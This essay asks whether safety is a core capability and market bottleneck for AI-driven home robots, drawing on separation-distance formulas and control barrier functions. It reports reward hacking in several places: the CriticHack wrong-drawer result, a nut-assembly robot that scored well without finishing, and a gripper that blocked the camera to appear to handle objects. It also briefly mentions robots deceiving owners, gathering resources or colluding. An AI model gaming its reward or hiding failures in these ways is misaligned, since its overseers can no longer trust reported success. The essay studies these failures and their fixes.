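# Safety as a core capability of robots and AI agents

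## What "safe" means for a robot in the home

Robot safety is the branch of robotics concerned with keeping moving machines from hurting people and animals or damaging property. For decades it dealt mostly with factories. Since 2023, engineers have been fitting robots with the same kind of large neural network that runs chatbots, and some companies want to sell machines that tidy, cook and do laundry in private homes. Some roboticists and AI researchers argue that safety in a home is a skill the robot needs, much like grasping, and that households will not buy a robot without it. An older view is that safety is a restriction engineers place on a robot once it works. The disagreement is hard to follow without distinguishing the several things people mean by "safe".

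Here, "home robot" means a mobile robot with arms, built to do varied chores in a private household. This excludes robot vacuum cleaners, which have no arms and do only one chore.

### Outside the fence

Most robots at work today are very different from a home robot. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million, and these typically repeat a single task, such as spray-painting cars or assembling circuit boards. Makers shipped roughly 2,500 humanoids in 2024, and one projection for 2026 is about 82,000.

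A factory robot gets much of its safety from its surroundings. It repeats a programmed path, so an engineer knows in advance everywhere the arm will go, and a fence keeps people out of that area. Opening the gate in the fence stops the robot, so it doesn't have to recognise people. Hsu (2026) points out in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap* that existing safety frameworks assume this kind of predictable machine in a controlled place.

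A robot in a home works without a fence or a fixed path. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the home as a changing environment shared with people and animals, where an object's contents, its material, the things it touches and what happened to it earlier can all determine whether the next movement is safe. For example, a full cup needs different handling near electronics than an empty one. Agility Robotics' *The Realistic Pathway to Home* compares general-purpose humanoids, which must go anywhere people go and help with much of what they do, with cars, which stay on the road and move in a few directions. The comparison suits the company's business, since it plans to train its robots in controlled sites first, but a humanoid in the home would still face more kinds of situations than a car does.

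### How an instruction becomes a movement

The software has changed as much as the setting. A robot foundation model is a large neural network, trained on broad data, that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot actions. A common kind is the vision-language-action model. Its developers start from a network that has already learned from the web how pictures and text relate, then train it further on recordings of robots at work, many of which come from people steering the robot by hand. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write such a model as

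$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t], \qquad A_t = [a_t, a_{t+1}, \dots, a_{t+H-1}]$$

At time $t$ the input $o_t$ consists of the camera images $I_t$, the instruction $\ell_t$ ("clean the kitchen") and the robot's measurements $q_t$ of its own body, such as its joint angles. The output $A_t$ is a chunk of the next $H$ small movements. The robot carries out the chunk, takes new images and computes another. A vague instruction needs an intermediate step, so the model $\pi_{0.5}$ first predicts a subtask in words and then the movements for it. It has cleaned homes that it never saw in training.

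Large models of this kind run a few times a second, but smooth motion needs commands tens of times a second, so the model sends commands in chunks. As a result, the robot spends part of its time acting on a slightly outdated view of the room. If a toddler walks in while the robot is carrying out a chunk, something faster than the model has to react.

Designers therefore put faster layers beneath the general-purpose model. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a paper by the group Grid Robotics, describes a design with three layers. The general-purpose model at the top interprets the request, picks the next step and checks the result. Skills such as grasping and navigation sit below it, and a real-time controller at the bottom keeps the body stable and within its limits. If the grasping skill reports that it has picked up a cup but the wrist camera still shows the cup on the shelf, the top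 layer detects the mismatch and tries again from another side. A separate monitor watches for events that need an immediate response, such as a person entering the workspace, and can slow or stop the motion by a fixed rule.

The model at the top need not be built for robotics. In an early evaluation that the paper cites, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra outperformed purpose-trained robot models on many benchmarks without training for those tasks. Using such a general model makes robots far more flexible, but it also means nobody can read a program beforehand to see what the robot will do in a given kitchen.

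### A robot cleans the kitchen

Suppose a family tells its robot to clean the kitchen while a small child plays on the floor.

Raw capability is the range of tasks the robot can complete and how often it completes them, regardless of any harm it does along the way. A robot that can load the dishwasher, wipe the counters and mop is highly capable in this sense. Reliability is how consistently the robot does what its user intended, over many attempts and in changing conditions. A robot that washes forty plates and drops the next one has a reliability problem. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a machine that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day still makes 100 mistakes a day.

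A robot can carry out its instructions reliably and still endanger people. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes an exercise in which a team told a robot dog to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds, overlooking another team's table less than five metres away. The robot followed the command and headed for the people at the table until the organiser grabbed it and switched it off. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey from the laboratory SparkLab and four universities, treats task capability and safety as two requirements that cannot replace each other. A high average success rate can hide rare, severe failures, and a robot that refuses every task is safe but useless.

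Doing nothing is not always safe either. The same survey notes that stopping suddenly can be dangerous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. Tsai and colleagues make a similar demand of robots that give up halfway through a task. If the kitchen robot gives up while holding a full pan, it still has to put the pan down somewhere sensible.

Physical safety means avoiding dangerous states of motion and force, such as collisions, crushing and falls. The robot violates it if it reaches for a sponge and hits the child with its elbow. This sense of safety has the cleanest mathematics. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) defines it as keeping the physical state of the robot and its environment out of an unsafe set. If $x_t$ is the state at time $t$ (positions, speeds, forces) and $F$ is the unsafe set, the robot is physically safe as long as $x_t$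 never enters $F$. When engineers can describe $F$ in terms of distances and forces, control theory can often give strong assurances that the robot will stay out of it. Research has concentrated on physical safety, where the tools are good. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on it.

Semantic safety means avoiding harm that one can foresee only by knowing what things are and what they do. For example, a robot that pours bleach into a bucket of ammonia fills the room with toxic gas, even though it hits nothing and uses no excessive force. Sinha and colleagues, who take the term from *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), give examples that include serving peanuts to someone with an allergy and leaving a blanket on a space heater. $F$ is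 hard to specify for this kind of harm. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every such rule, and extremely hard even to define a state space in which to write the rules.

Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its users and society want, including wishes they did not state. For example, a robot might find a dusty, chipped teapot at the back of a shelf and throw it out, when it was the grandmother's. The robot hurts nobody and carries out the movement correctly, but it does something the family would not have wanted. Sinha and colleagues say alignment concerns whether a robot *should* do something in the eyes of the people it affects, rather than whether it *could*.

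Perceived safety is how safe a robot seems to the people near it. Parents might switch off a robot that swings abruptly between sink and cupboard, even if it never came close to anyone. Research on human–robot interaction has found that people feel safer when a robot's motion reveals its goal early and matches what they expect, but developers train most robot foundation models for task performance alone. People can also underestimate danger, because a slow robot with rounded edges may look harmless until it picks up a bottle of bleach.

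### Three sources of risk

Sinha and colleagues sort the risks of such robots by source. *Contextual hazards* are dangers that depend on the wider circumstances as well as the robot's physical state, and this category covers both physical and semantic safety. *Misalignment* is behaviour that goes against the values of users or society even though the user meant no harm. *Adversarial actors* are people who misuse or attack a robot.

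Misalignment is a broad category. The fault can lie in the robot's plan (it decides that the teapot belongs in the bin), in its movements (it rightly decides to pick up a bag of chips but crushes them), or in a mismatch between a sensible-sounding plan and what the arm then does. The category also includes perceived safety, rude gestures, and long-run worries that robots might deceive their owners, gather resources or collude with one another. In the modest domestic example of deception, a cleaning robot sweeps trash under the rug. The experimental evidence the paper cites for deception and hidden collusion comes from AI systems without bodies.

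In the kitchen, an adversarial actor might be a visitor who talks the robot into leaving the gas on, or a stranger who reaches it over the network. Many robot foundation models are too large to run on the robot, so camera images and commands travel to and from a data centre, and an attacker can intercept or alter them on the way. Cameras in the home also put privacy at risk. In 2020 a Roomba vacuum cleaner, a much simpler machine, recorded a woman on the toilet.

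This scheme has no separate branch for reliability. It accounts for a robot's unreliability only when that causes harm, which is one reason the terms overlap in practice.

### Where the terms overlap

When a knife slips from a robot's gripper and cuts a child's foot, the robot has failed at its task and injured someone. The same slip over an empty sink would have been a nuisance. Sinha and colleagues list dropped objects under physical safety. *The case for physical AI safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, ranks such failures from inconvenient (the robot freezes) through costly (it destroys something fragile) to harmful (it collides with a person or an animal). But it treats all of these as ordinary product defects and reserves "safety" for cases where models do well in tests and then cause unexpected harm. If the dropped knife counts as a safety failure, then building a better gripper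 is safety work, and much of what makes a robot useful also makes it safer. Under the essay's narrower definition, usefulness and safety overlap much less.

The bleach example looks like a clear case of semantic safety, but Sinha and colleagues introduce it as a matter of user intent, because a person who asks a robot to "clean the kitchen" expects, without saying so, that it won't produce toxic gas. Both readings are reasonable, since an observer would see the same behavior from two different failures. A model with no information about the reaction lacks semantic knowledge, while a model that predicts the gas and pours anyway to get a cleaner floor is misaligned. The crushed chips are similarly ambiguous, since an engineer could also attribute them to poor grip control.

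One experiment shows how hard it can be to classify a safety failure. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put five Claude models through six everyday scenarios, once as written hypotheticals and once with the model steering a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing. When steering the robot, they often misread their surroundings, and one of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so the 30% rate doesn't predict how often this would happen in real homes. Bringing a toddler a knife is a breach of semantic safety, and the researchers describe the models as less aligned and less safe in this setting. But they attribute the failures to misunderstanding the environment, which would make the problem at least partly a lack of capability.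 More training on the danger of giving knives to toddlers might therefore do little to fix it.

There is no sharp boundary between physical and semantic safety. Sinha and colleagues place them on a spectrum with two axes, how much the judgement depends on context and how long the harm takes to arrive. It takes little context to judge that an elbow in the face is harmful, and the harm is immediate. Judging that a blanket on a heater is dangerous requires knowing that heaters get hot, and the blanket may take an hour to catch fire. Tsai and colleagues describe a case in between, in which a robot moves a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the table's edge. The arm stays well clear of the pitcher, so a program that checks only for collisions approves the movement, and the cord pulls the pitcher over. The harm is mechanical and almost immediate, but foreseeing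 it requires working out what the cord will do.

### A limit or an ability

Behind these definitions lie two pictures of what safety is.

One view treats safety as a limit on the robot. Engineers build a robot that can do the chores and then restrict it, with a lower top speed, a weaker grip or a ban on using the stove. A typical safeguard is the safety filter, a program that checks each intended movement and, if it would be dangerous, changes it as little as possible. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a similar but simpler check in Thea, a system through which an AI model operates a robot. Before the robot drives anywhere, the check takes a fresh reading of the free space around it, blocks the move if no direction is clear, and otherwise shortens the move to fit. The designers put the check outside the model so that the model cannot skip or override it. On this view,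 a safe robot is the finished robot minus whatever speed, strength or range of tasks its safeguards take away.

In the other view, safety is an ability that somebody has to build. To keep bleach away from ammonia, the robot must read labels, keep track of what is in the bucket and predict what the mixture will do. Thea's filter measures clearance, so it cannot identify what is in a bottle. Sinha and colleagues share this view and argue that safety cannot wait until after a capable robot exists.

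Working systems often treat safety as both an ability and a constraint. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* lists safety among eight abilities for evaluating a robot's top layer, then describes it as a constraint on the other seven. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares semantic, physical and operational safeguards to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, none of them a perfect barrier. A safeguard in such a stack could be a learned skill or a hard stop.

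If safety is a limit on the kitchen robot, removing its safeguards would let it work faster and take on more chores. If safety is an ability, removing them would take away abilities the robot needs for the chores themselves, such as telling one bottle from another or noticing a child at its feet.

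## The argument, premise by premise

If safety is an ability, somebody has to pay to build it, and the researchers Stuart Russell and Ben Garfinkel have argued that robot makers will have little choice but to do so. Russell argues that one terrible incident in one home would ruin the market for every maker. Garfinkel's argument is that developers can't build a useful house-cleaning robot until they know how to give it the right goals.

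### The cat and the empty fridge

Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made his case in a June 2016 article for Scientific American, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* Most of the article concerns superintelligent machines that pursue the wrong objective, but near the end he turns to household robots. If one badly designed robot cooks the family cat because it gives the cat's nutritional value more weight than its sentimental value, he writes, "the domestic robot industry will be out of business." Makers therefore have a strong economic reason to build robots that take human values into account.

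Russell described the scene in more detail a year later in a TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017). The parents are late from work, the children are hungry, the fridge is empty, and the robot sees the cat. The next day's headline is "Deranged robot cooks kitty for family dinner." Russell concludes that there will be an incentive to get values right long before anyone builds a superintelligent machine. His slides for *Provably Beneficial AI* list the same point under reasons for optimism.

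The robot in this story can catch, prepare and cook an animal, so its raw capability is high, but it lacks alignment. Russell proposes a robot whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and learns about them by observing people. In a later version of the story, reported in Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won’t feed you the cat)*, the robot he would prefer phones the mother to ask whether the cat is an acceptable ingredient. A robot that is unsure does better by asking, because a call takes a minute and a wrong guess could kill the cat.

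The prediction that one incident would end the industry is probably too strong. In June 2026 a video showed a humanoid accidentally kicking a child in the chest, and Ulanoff (2026), in *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it*, called for keeping robots away from people until they are completely safe. The humanoid industry carried on. A robot cooking a pet might provoke a stronger reaction, but the argument requires only that incidents lose makers enough sales to make prevention worthwhile.

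If Russell is right that one maker's mistake would ruin the market for all of them, careful companies would suffer along with the careless one, and a small start-up that cuts corners would bear only a fraction of the damage it causes. The industry as a whole would have a huge incentive to be safe, but each company's incentive would be smaller.

### A robot that removes dust

Garfinkel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, gave the construction version in a 2020 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He imagines developers who want a robot that cleans a house as well as a human cleaner. They use reinforcement learning with a hand-written reward, a common method at the time.

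In reinforcement learning the robot tries things out, a program gives each step a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Formally, training looks for a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises the expected total reward

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $T$ is the last step. Somebody has to write the code that computes $r_t$. For a cleaning robot, an obvious choice is the number of grams of dust it removes from the house at that step.

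This reward counts only dust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 50 grams of dust on the floors and shelves and 10 grams inside the sofa cushions. A robot that vacuums and wipes scores 50. One that also rips the cushions open scores 60, so training favours ripping. Throwing out a dusty heirloom is also quicker than wiping it, and the reward has no term for the heirloom. The code therefore rewards behaviour that the family would call vandalism.

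The programmer can patch the reward by subtracting 100 points for each torn cushion and 100 for each object thrown away. Now the robot leaves empty crisp packets on the floor, because it loses points for binning them. To fix that, the programmer has to set a separate penalty for every object, low for the packet and high for the heirloom, but the heirloom's value depends on family history that a camera can't detect. The program also needs a way to detect each kind of damage before it can subtract points for it. The penalties cover only the damage the programmer thought of, and training keeps searching for high-scoring behavior, including behavior that causes other kinds of damage.

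Garfinkel concludes that simple lines of code won't capture what people care about in a house, and that nobody would release a robot that wrecks homes to minimise dust. Developers first need ways to convey goals without writing them out by hand, which is a problem that alignment researchers work on. On this view, developers can't produce a useful robot until they make progress on alignment. The argument doesn't depend on a scandal or frightened buyers, because developers would see the robot shred furniture in their own laboratory.

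### Robots that learn from people

Robot foundation models learn chores from recordings instead, so their training doesn't begin with a reward for dust. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence trained the model in $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, along with images and text from the web. The humanoid maker Figure has gone further in replacing written rules. Figure reports in *Introducing Helix 02* that a controller trained on over 1,000 hours of human motion data and on practice in simulation replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. In Figure's *Project Go-Big*, a robot learned to walk through cluttered homes in response to spoken commands. It learned this from video that people recorded while going about their day, without any robot demonstrations.

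This changes Garfinkel's case a good deal. People who demonstrate cleaning don't tear up cushions, so a model that imitates them has very little tendency to do so. Nobody has to list the sofa as valuable, because the model learns from people who already treat sofas with care. It also gets general knowledge from the web text, such as the fact that old teapots are sometimes keepsakes.

Whether this supports or refutes Garfinkel depends on what counts as an alignment technique. He said developers would need a way to convey goals without hand-writing them. On a broad definition, learning from demonstrations qualifies, so he was right and developers have partly overcome the obstacle. On a narrower definition, developers built robots that can clean unfamiliar homes without solving much of what researchers mean by the alignment problem. A model that copies a cleaner's movements hasn't necessarily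 learned what the cleaner was trying to protect. Russell's third principle demands more than copying, since he wants the robot to infer people's values from their choices. Either way, the claim that nobody can build a useful cleaning robot before solving alignment is weaker than it was in 2020.

### The reward comes back

However, a robot that only imitates can't do much better than its demonstrators (*An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2025). Its small errors also lead it into situations that no demonstration covered, where it makes larger ones. To overcome these limits, developers let the robot practise, which requires a reward.

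The reward that Amin and colleagues use is very simple:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the attempt succeeded} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the attempt failed} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $T$ is the last step of the attempt and $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large penalty. Each step subtracts a point, so a quick success scores higher than a slow one, and any success scores higher than a failure. With this method the robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. On some of the hardest tasks, its hourly completions more than doubled and its failure rate roughly halved.

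Under this reward, two successful attempts score differently only if one is faster, so the definition of success has to cover everything else a household cares about. In the espresso test, an attempt succeeds only if the robot finishes within 200 seconds without a critical mistake, such as spilling the coffee or dropping the portafilter (the handle that holds the grounds). The definition covers those mistakes because somebody thought of them. If it leaves out scratches, an attempt that scratches the worktop scores as well as an equally fast one that doesn't. This is Garfinkel's problem again, but milder, because a person who judges the outcome can notice damage that no programmer listed.

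The form is also milder because of where the robot starts. Developers often reward the robot for scoring well while penalising it for straying far from its earlier behaviour. The ideal result of such training has a known formula. If $p_{\text{old}}(\tau)$ is the probability that the robot makes attempt $\tau$ before training and $R(\tau)$ is the attempt's total reward, then

$$p_{\text{new}}(\tau) \propto p_{\text{old}}(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$$

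where a larger $\beta$ keeps the robot closer to its old behaviour. Training multiplies the probabilities that are already there. A robot that learned from human cleaners almost never rips cushions, and multiplying a number near zero by a moderate factor leaves it near zero. The danger lies in mistakes that the robot already makes fairly often and that the reward scores too generously.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) observed this in *CriticHack*. They told a robot to open the middle of several drawers and trained it with Robometer, a learned model that judges from eight camera frames whether an attempt succeeded. Before this training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of simulated attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points and its wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. When the researchers instead trained it using the simulator's record of whether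 the right drawer had opened, its success rate rose by 13.9 points and its wrong-drawer rate hardly changed. On a physical robot arm, training with Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials.

An invented example shows how a robot's success rate and its rate of opening the wrong drawer can rise together. Suppose the robot succeeds in 20% of attempts, opens the wrong drawer in 15% and achieves nothing in 65%, and the judge's scores double the weight of any attempt that opens a drawer. The weights become 40, 30 and 65, which gives about 30% successes, 22% wrong drawers and 48% attempts that achieve nothing.

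Developers could easily miss this. They usually check that the judge can tell successes from failures and that the success rate goes up, and here both checks passed. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher about 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, it did so only about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The overall figure was high because the robot made almost no progress in most failures, which made them easy to tell from successes.

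Luo and colleagues also found a fix, which was to rescore each attempt on images edited to return every object not named in the instruction to its starting place, so that the robot earned no credit for moving it. Success then rose by 14.1 points, and wrong-drawer failures stayed close to their old level. The fix made the robot better behaved without making it less useful. These were small models trained for single tasks, and opening the wrong drawer is mostly harmless, but the same error would matter more if the robot picked the wrong bottle from under the sink.

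A bad judge can also fail as one would expect from Garfinkel's argument. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot training to assemble a nut earned higher and higher scores from an AI judge but never completed the task. Garfinkel recalled a simulated gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be handling the object. No company could sell such robots, so their developers have to fix the reward. Luo and colleagues' robot is a harder case for the construction argument because it became both more useful and more error-prone, and a developer who looked only at the success rate would have shipped it.

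### Safety from the start

Sinha and colleagues also argue that developers should centre their decisions on safety at every stage, from collecting data to choosing hardware. They call it a common misconception that developers can deal with safety once a sufficiently capable robot exists.

Some of their reasons are concrete. Developers mostly record experts who succeed, so the robot learns little about what failure and danger look like, and recording those may endanger people. A robot without memory won't know that someone loosened a jar's lid earlier, and may pick up the jar by the lid. A robot without a sense of smell will serve spoiled milk however good its software is. The milk is probably their best example, since a software update can't add a sensor. Missing data is easier to add later, though collecting it may be slow and expensive.

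*Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025) also calls for treating safety as a "first-class design constraint" rather than a secondary feature. Bernt Børnich, chief executive of the humanoid robot maker 1X, told NVIDIA's AI Podcast that being careful around a pet is part of what makes a robot truly intelligent. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but he also has to decide what his engineers work on.

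However, there is a serious engineering case for keeping safety and capability separate. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) argues from robotics that stronger guarantees often require this separation, so that no single model has to be capable, aligned and safe in every context. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) likewise argues against relying on a single network for safety, because homes, tasks and safety requirements change after training. A separate safeguard is easier to inspect and update, and a different team could build it, perhaps after the robot already works.

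The disagreement is narrower in practice than it looks. Sinha and colleagues also recommend safeguards that run alongside the main model, but they point out that a safeguard for a general-purpose robot may need an understanding of danger as broad as the robot's range of tasks. Someone must build that understanding wherever it sits in the machine, though whether they can leave it until last is a separate question.

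The design claim is also hard to reconcile with Garfinkel's. If developers couldn't build a capable robot without first solving safety, nobody would need to warn them against trying. Sinha and colleagues' warning makes sense only if a company can get quite far with a capable but unsafe robot and then find that safety is expensive to add.

### Five premises

Taken together, these arguments are meant to show that safety is what stands between today's robots and the family home. That conclusion needs five premises:

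1. Safety is an ability that somebody must build.
2. Buyers refuse robots they think unsafe.
3. What buyers think tracks how safe the robot really is, or else someone other than the buyer enforces safety.
4. This pressure reaches all the harms that matter.
5. The other abilities a home robot needs arrive sooner than safety does.

Premises 1 to 3 make safety a precondition for selling home robots widely. If buyers refuse robots they think are unsafe, a robot has to seem safe before it sells. Premise 3 is needed to conclude that the robot must also be safe. Without that premise, a maker could satisfy customers with rounded edges and a friendly voice and leave the dangerous behaviour unfixed. Premise 1 adds that making robots safe takes real work. If engineers could make any robot safe enough by lowering its top speed, safety would still be necessary, but it would be easy to achieve.

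Russell's cat story supplies premise 2 and assumes premise 3, since a robot that cooks the cat is obviously unsafe. Garfinkel's cleaning robot mostly supports premise 1. It also suggests that the argument can sometimes do without buyers, because developers themselves reject a robot that destroys furniture. This works only for failures that developers notice, and the example of the wrong drawers shows that they can miss some.

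How much safety the market delivers depends on premise 4. A family will notice the same evening that its cat is missing and know which robot to blame. But it may never learn that a stranger obtained footage from the robot's camera, and a neighbour whom the robot injures is not the manufacturer's customer. Safety could still be a precondition in such a world, but only for the harms that reduce sales. Russell's hope that the market will sort out values before superintelligence arrives extends this premise furthest, because it assumes that fixing what upsets customers will also fix what endangers everyone. Garfinkel's interviewer pressed him on the related worry that an advanced system might hide its failures.

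### Why a precondition need not be the bottleneck

Even if premises 1 to 4 are all true, it doesn't follow that safety is the bottleneck for home robots. The bottleneck is the precondition that makers meet last, so it determines when home robots become available.

A battery shows the difference. It is clearly a precondition, because a mobile robot needs one, engineers had to develop it, and no household would keep a robot that stopped after five minutes. Buyers would also learn within an hour how long it lasts. But Merritt (2025) reports in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that 1X's home robot NEO already runs for four hours on a charge. That is enough time to empty a dishwasher and fold some laundry. Doubling the battery life would add little while the robot still can't fold laundry.

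The relation between the dates is simple. If $t_i$ is the date on which makers meet precondition $i$, wide sales can begin at

$$T_{\text{sales}} = \max(t_{\text{battery}},\, t_{\text{safety}},\, t_{\text{chores}},\, t_{\text{price}},\, \dots)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that batteries were good enough in 2025, price and safety are good enough in 2029, and robots can do enough chores in 2031. Sales begin in 2031. If a breakthrough achieves safety in 2027, sales still begin in 2031, even though robots can't be sold without it. If safety arrives in 2029 as before but robots can do enough chores in 2028, sales begin in 2029, and safety and price both cause the remaining delay. We can therefore find the bottleneck by asking how the sales date would change if one precondition were met earlier and the others stayed the same.

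People often mistake a claim that something is necessary for a claim that it is the bottleneck. Rachman and colleagues imagine humanoids helping in care homes in 2036 and write that this future "will remain a fiction without robotics safety." That is very plausible, but robots in care homes would also need hands that can hold a cup. Only premise 5 singles out safety. It is a claim about the order in which abilities arrive, so examples about cats or frightened parents can't establish it.

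Garfinkel's thought experiment gives some support to premise 5. His robot can already find dust inside a cushion and lacks only the right goals, so the skill comes before the goals. Training on demonstrations undermines this support, because the robot learns the skill and a rough version of the goal from the same recordings.

Premises 1 and 5 are also in some tension. The more safety depends on the abilities that chores require, the less sense it makes to say that those abilities will arrive first and safety later. A robot that can't tell bleach from vinegar fails at both cleaning and safety for the same reason, and one improvement would bring both dates forward. Safety can be the bottleneck only if some part of it is still missing once the robot can do the chores well.

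The date when a robot meets the safety precondition also depends on its tasks. Tsai and colleagues point out that a more capable robot can enter more kinds of hazardous situations, and that its added capability doesn't show that its protections cover them. A robot that only folds laundry on a table needs far less protection than one that also cooks, so a company could meet the precondition earlier by selling a robot that never goes near the stove. Each chore the company adds later may need new safeguards before the robot can do it in a home.

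## How better safeguards let a robot work faster and closer to people

Premise 1, the claim that safety is an ability somebody must build, is easiest to test on physical safety because engineers can measure it in metres and seconds. Factories have run robots alongside workers for years, so there are also figures on the drawbacks of safeguards and the benefits of better ones.

### How far away the robot must stay

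The basic rule comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for industrial robots that share space with workers. The robot must always be able to stop before it and a person meet. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the distance this takes:

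$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Here $S_h$ is how far the person can travel before the robot has stopped, $S_r$ is how far the robot travels while it reacts, and $S_s$ is how far it travels while braking. The other terms are margins. $C$ covers how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before being detected, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. An engineer who can't measure the person's speed has to assume 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk.

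Suppose the person approaches at speed $v_h$ and the robot at speed $v_r$. The robot reacts in time $T_r$ and then brakes evenly for time $T_s$. Its average speed while braking is half its starting speed, which gives the simplified form in *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*:

$$S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + \tfrac{1}{2} v_r T_s + \text{margins}$$

Suppose the robot moves at 1.0 m/s and brakes in 0.3 s, with margins of 0.2 m. The table compares a slow reaction with a quick one.

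| Part of the distance | Reaction time 0.5 s | Reaction time 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.28 m | 0.64 m |
| Robot's travel while it reacts | 0.50 m | 0.10 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Margins | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Total | 2.13 m | 1.09 m |

In a kitchen three metres wide, the robot with slower sensing would hardly move while anyone else was cooking. Quicker sensing gives it more than a metre of extra working space without any change to its motors or brakes. Engineers can also use the gain to let the robot move faster. If the robot with slower sensing had to work 1.09 m from a person, with the same brakes and margins, the formula would limit it to about 0.09 m/s, less than a tenth of the speed of the robot with quicker sensing.

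Real systems can get closer than this. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) describes an arm that moves at 0.3 m/s, reacts in 0.08 s and stops in 0.15 s, which gives a separation distance of roughly 0.35 m. But that figure assumes the person moves at 0.8 m/s, half the usual value, and a running child would be faster.

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the second part of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218, absorbed most of the 2016 specification and put the separation distance in a mandatory annex, which gives the rule firmer standing. The standard excludes consumer products for household use, so makers of home robots can use the formula as a guide to the physics but don't have to meet it.

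### What better sensing gains in a factory

Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, measured how much time a robot saves by tracking the people near it. Their robot arm tightened three screws on an engine block while a worker did other jobs around it. Without any sensor, the arm always had to move slowly enough that a collision would be harmless. When a camera and a neural network tracked the worker's body, the arm could speed up whenever the worker was far enough away, and it finished up to 35% sooner. It also finished more than 15% sooner than with a conventional laser scanner.

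The best of the four tracking methods processed each image slowly, so it needed extra distance to allow for the delay. It still outperformed the others because it located body parts more accurately and kept track of them when they were partly hidden. Less robust trackers lost the worker more often, and the arm slowed down each time. The experiment involved one person and one task. The system has no safety certificate, and some of the gain might disappear once engineers added the margins that certification requires.

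In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) used a camera to record where people stood over several shifts in two real production cells. Workers kept to a small area in front of the machine, which meant that the protective distance in one cell could shrink from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells.

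A smaller zone causes fewer stops when people are only walking past, but it also gives the robot less room to brake, so the robot may have to run more slowly. The best size depends on how many people pass by, which has to be measured. The right setting would presumably differ between a hallway and a utility room, and between a weekday morning and midnight.

Even better safeguards can slow production. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), the robot's stop zone was a set of spheres around its arm that grew as the robot sped up and shrank as it slowed. Production took 11% longer than it would have without safety interventions. A conventional method that adjusts speed by distance slowed production more. Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey in which 75% of German robot integrators (the firms that install robots in factories) said safety standards limit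 what their robots can achieve.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

In its simplest form a protective zone works like a tripwire, and the robot halts when someone crosses the line. A control barrier function is a kind of safety filter that lets the speed fall gradually instead. An engineer chooses a function $h(x)$ of the state $x$ that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. Many times a second, the filter solves a small optimisation problem, which *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) states in essentially this form:

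$$u^* = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{nom}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

Here $u_{\text{nom}}$ is the command from the robot's main controller, $u^*$ is the command the motors receive, and $\alpha$ is a positive number. The filter picks the command closest to $u_{\text{nom}}$ that doesn't let $h$ shrink too fast. $h$ may shrink quickly when it is large, but may not shrink at all at the boundary, where it is zero. A robot that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, as long as a permitted command always exists.

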